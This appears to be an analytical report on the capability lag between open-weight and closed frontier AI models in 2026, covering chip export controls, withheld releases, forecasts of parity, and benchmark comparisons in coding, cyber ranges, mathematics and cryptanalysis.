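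A shortage of chips should slow developers most on tasks where each attempt takes a lot of computing power, such as handling million-token inputs or carrying out attacks that last many hours. Moonshot's late arrival at a million tokens and the longer lag on whole attacks are both consistent with this. But a shortage cannot explain why the same developers, with the same chips, cut their lag in coding from 15 months to one or two while falling slightly further behind on most other measures.

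The lags also don't show how followers would do under fully effective export controls, because the controls had gaps. Before a US rule of November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia's GB300 chips despite the controls.

### Restricted and delayed releases

If a leading developer withholds a model from general release, the public frontier is lower and followers look closer than they are. In April 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% on CyberGym and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to Citizen Hacker. That put GLM-5.1 about level with the public frontier, but the restricted Mythos Preview had scored 83.1%.

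scaling01 thought that restrictions of this kind were the most likely explanation for Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, and predicted that it would look very different once OpenAI and Anthropic released their next models. The score gap did widen. K3 was about 3 points behind Fable 5 on the ECI at launch, and about 12 behind GPT-6 Astra's score of 169 that autumn. But when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, the model was only 64 days behind on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. Withholding had hidden some of the leaders' progress without making Moonshot's short lag on that kind of test disappear.

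The closed frontier had moved further in hacking. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest range, a well-secured network with no known way in. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. Astra was already on sale in September, before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 alone makes the open-weight model look closer to the frontier than it was.

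Restrictions could also lengthen the real lag by leaving followers less to copy and study, but the effect is limited because they don't last long. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. The strongest hacking abilities stayed restricted for longer, since OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using them. Followers delay releases too, though Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks.

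## Where parity may come next

The simplest way to forecast parity is to add a past lag to the date when a leader reached a new level. With a lag of six months, for example, open-weight models would take until June 2027 to match a closed model from December 2026. This works only if the lag is stable, the new capability resembles earlier ones, the leaders release what they have, and the followers keep their computing power and access to the leaders' models. The lag has been roughly stable, but the other three assumptions looked weaker at the end of 2026 than at the start of the year.

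### How well the assumptions hold

Lags on public indexes have risen and fallen without a clear trend. Raschka's figures for the lag when a model's weights were released are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI's average of four months in early 2026 was close to its average of about three months in 2025. These results support a range of about two to six months on public tests. On private tests, *How far behind are open models* found lags of 8 to 10 months.

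The lag in one capability is a poor guide to the lag in another. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind the frontier on its general index. In September, it found them about seven months behind on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so if the rise was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

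Leading developers also hold back some of their strongest capabilities, so a follower can match every released model and still be behind. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, and in December both Anthropic and OpenAI withheld new methods of breaking cryptography.

### Chips after November 2026

Chinese developers used to get around US export controls by using Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad.

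Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last. A developer's lag keeps growing until its next model appears, so the average is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases. If Moonshot were always 64 days behind at release, moving from a six-month cycle to a twelve-month one would raise its average lag from about five months to eight.

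The lag at release would probably grow too. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, so Moonshot's latest gains depended on chips. Chinese chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to improve its AI hardware substantially by 2030, but expects export controls to limit its most important ways of scaling up.

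The effect on open-weight models as a whole could be smaller. The US government may grant some licences, and other Chinese developers will release models while Moonshot works on its next one, unless they lose access too. Developers may also have done much of the training for models due in early 2027 before the rule took effect.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro's results can now be used to test several forecasts from the summer of 2026. Dborin extended a trend line to the day when the open-weight lag would reach zero, and scaling01 predicted when Chinese models would reach an ECI of 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind in cyber (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

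| Forecast | Predicted date or lag | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin's line: no lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3 December 2026 | Missed |
| scaling01: Moonshot reaches an ECI of 161 | 23 December 2026 (90% interval: 7 November to 22 February) | Probably early, on 24 October |
| scaling01: Z.ai reaches 161 | 31 December 2026 (24 October to 21 April) | Undecided |
| scaling01: Chinese models as a group reach 161 | 7 March 2027 (28 December to 18 June) | Probably early, on 24 October |
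| Strait: lag in cyber | 5 to 7 months | About right for attacks on simulated networks |

The missed December date was a failure of the trend line rather than of Dborin, who offered the date as a warning against trusting a single index. The lag came closest to zero in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model came second at launch with 55, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 53.

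Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The near-tie on this index had lasted less than six weeks.

scaling01's forecasts contradict one another. If Moonshot or Z.ai reaches 161 in December, then a Chinese model has reached 161 in December, so March can't be the best estimate for the whole group. If each company had an even chance of getting there by the end of the year, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was 75%. The estimate for the group should therefore have been earlier than the estimate for either company.

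Even the December date for Moonshot was probably too late. Epoch AI's September ECI scores, which predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, put Kimi K3 at 157.3, almost two points above the preliminary figure scaling01 had used. That left 3.7 points to gain. At the 13.8 points a year scaling01 had measured for Moonshot, gaining them would take 97 days from K3's launch, until 21 October. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro three days later, on 24 October.

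Raschka's figures also suggest that the new model passed an ECI of 161. It scored higher on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index than Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5. But extra post-training could have helped Kimi more on agentic tests than on the mathematics and knowledge tests that also count towards the ECI, so an official score could still be lower.

Strait's estimate held up better than the others. On AISI's ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro was between 4.9 and 6.9 months behind the Mythos models when its weights came out. Barry independently estimated that a different Chinese model lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. But Strait was describing the lag in June, and the estimate worked as a forecast only because followers improved as abruptly as the leaders had. It also doesn't extend to writing exploits, an ability that Maier reported Moonshot had deliberately reduced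 in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Level on an index, behind in a skill

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a leading index but was clearly worse at some difficult work:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, at Kimi's launch | 55 | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Moonshot's figures) | 65.7% | 58.2% |
| sudo L7: decisions of a senior engineer | 16.7% | 31.1% |
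| Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range | Never completed | Succeeded in every run it completed |

The top two rows overlap because Artificial Analysis includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the ten tests in its index. Surge AI created sudo L7 and named it after a senior grade of software engineer. Its 60 tasks require an agent to navigate an unfamiliar system, choose a design, spot hidden risks, and recognise when working code should not be released.

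With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error is about nine points for Kimi and twelve for Astra, so Astra's lead is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Scores also varied widely among closed models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6%, about three times Kimi's score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly less than Kimi, so Moonshot had parity with Google's model on this test.

A forecast of parity on a general index can come true while a customer or government still sees a large gap in the skill it cares about. Epoch AI addresses this by calculating separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cyber on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160. Lags on these indexes would be a better basis for forecasts than the general lag.

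### Mathematics

Open-weight models will probably reach parity next on long coding tasks, because lagging developers have gained most in coding and programs can check much of the work. Parity in advanced mathematics looks further off, even though programs can check many of its answers too.

Voloskovets, summarising early-2026 results on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems, puts Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind on the first three of the test's four levels. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only one of these models to solve any problems on the hardest level, and it solved one of 48. GPT-5 Pro solved six and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think five. With counts this small, one or two more solutions could change the estimated lag by months.

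The lag had not clearly shortened by July. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released 217 days earlier, so its lag was more than 7.1 months, compared with 4.9 months on the general index. Using an expensive Pro model for comparison may make the mathematics lag look somewhat longer, but the general figure also includes Pro models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro had shown a similar weakness. It nearly matched the leading models on competition problems where they scored above 90%, but fell far behind on the hardest set. Parity in mathematics will probably come in stages, on school competition problems long before research problems.

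### Long unsupervised work

For long tasks, the most optimistic estimate comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found open models 4.4 months behind. It put the doubling time at 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. At the closed models' pace, a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

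2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

When the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, roughly Mozilla's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an open model that follows the trend for open models would manage tasks of about seven hours.

This estimate rests on little data, because METR added no Chinese model in the six months after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The faster doubling time for open models may therefore reflect a few older releases rather than progress in 2026.

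Moonshot has since published its own demonstration, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of a walking human. After 167 assignments and 420 reviews, the figure could walk for 11.2 seconds without collapsing. This shows that the model can sustain a long project, but Moonshot chose the example and did not describe a closed model attempting it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's private test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for Kimi K3.

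Parity will probably come sooner for long tasks with a clear test of success than for those that need judgement along the way. The results on sudo L7 suggest this, since Kimi did well on Terminal-Bench's strict automatic tests but poorly when it had to decide what was worth building.

### AI research, biology and cryptanalysis

Nobody appears to have published a lag between open and closed models for AI research, biology or cryptanalysis. Of the three, AI research has the most evidence. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 performed as well as Claude Fable 5 at optimising GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware. GLM-5.2 had also matched Claude Opus 4.8 at improving small language models.

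Both of these tasks produce a number that a model can work to improve, but choosing which question to investigate or recognising that a promising result is a mistake does not. Epoch AI concluded in October that AI could not yet automate AI research, so there is no complete ability for a follower to match. Followers may already match the frontier on parts of the job, but that wouldn't establish parity across all of it.

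There is less evidence about biology. None of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published with Kimi K3 specifically tested biology or chemistry. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions that includes biology, but answering exam questions is very different from guiding an experiment.

Laboratory work is also slow and expensive to check, so developers cannot easily train a model on thousands of scored attempts. If closed developers block the most dangerous biological requests, lagging developers also have few relevant answers to copy. For both reasons, practical skills will probably take longer to match than knowledge, but only a direct comparison could confirm this.

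Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is the hardest case to forecast. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They didn't name the algorithms or reveal their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which resists attacks by future quantum computers.

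The two closed labs may have reached this ability close together, but they announced it jointly, so it is unclear which was first. No model with the ability has been released and no public test measures it, so other developers have nothing to compare their own models with. A Chinese developer could find the same weaknesses without disclosing them, and outsiders would never know it had reached parity.

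The nearest ability with a measured lag is advanced mathematics. If followers were seven months behind the December announcement, they would find the weaknesses in July 2027, just after both companies' mid-2027 deadline for their own switch to the newer standards. Organisations that move more slowly would have hardly any margin. Seven months is only an illustration, because knowing that the weaknesses exist could shorten the search, while the secrecy about methods and the new limits on chips could lengthen it.

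### Will the lag shrink or grow?

The answer depends on which side is improving faster. If both improve steadily:

change in lag per month = 1 − (follower's pace ÷ leader's pace)

A negative result means that the lag is shrinking. Mozilla's doubling times imply that the followers are improving 1.41 times as fast as the leaders, so the lag would shrink by 0.41 months every month and vanish in about eleven months. But in scaling01's ECI trends, Anthropic gained 18.1 points a year, even excluding Mythos Preview, while Moonshot gained 13.8, so Moonshot's lag behind Anthropic would grow by almost three months a year.

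Cloutier and colleagues make the most prominent case that the lag will keep shrinking. They argue that each new era has taken less time to match, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can already do much of the coding and agentic work behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Mozilla agrees that open models have caught up on capability and price, but adds that the gap reopens with every release cycle.

However, scaling01 predicts that Chinese models will not catch up on the ECI and thinks the measured gap understates the real one. Chinese models need more tokens for the same result, and American labs are building much larger models. Epoch AI also suspects that the gap is understated, because some evidence suggests that open-weight developers optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. The WeirdML analysis found that the lag had been growing since January 2025 on both public and private tests.

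These disagreements are partly about which index to use. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01's own trend lines projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027 and that Chinese models would pass American ones late in 2027. The February date looks unlikely now that Kimi K3.1 Pro has fallen 11 to 12 points behind.

The latest jump at the frontier supports the case for a widening gap, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record ECI of 174 in November, about 11 points above Fable 5's score in June. That rise was nearly twice as fast as the earlier trend. But 174 is at the top of Epoch's 90% interval for mid-November (164 to 174), so the score could still be an unusually good result on the old trend. Mythos Preview had also looked like a break from the trend in April, and followers kept pace afterwards.

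The chip rule is a better reason to expect a longer lag in 2027, because it could slow the followers without slowing the leaders. An early test will be Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, its next major model, which would be due in early 2027 on a six-month cycle. A delay until the summer or later would fit the company's reported warning, although the delay could have other causes.
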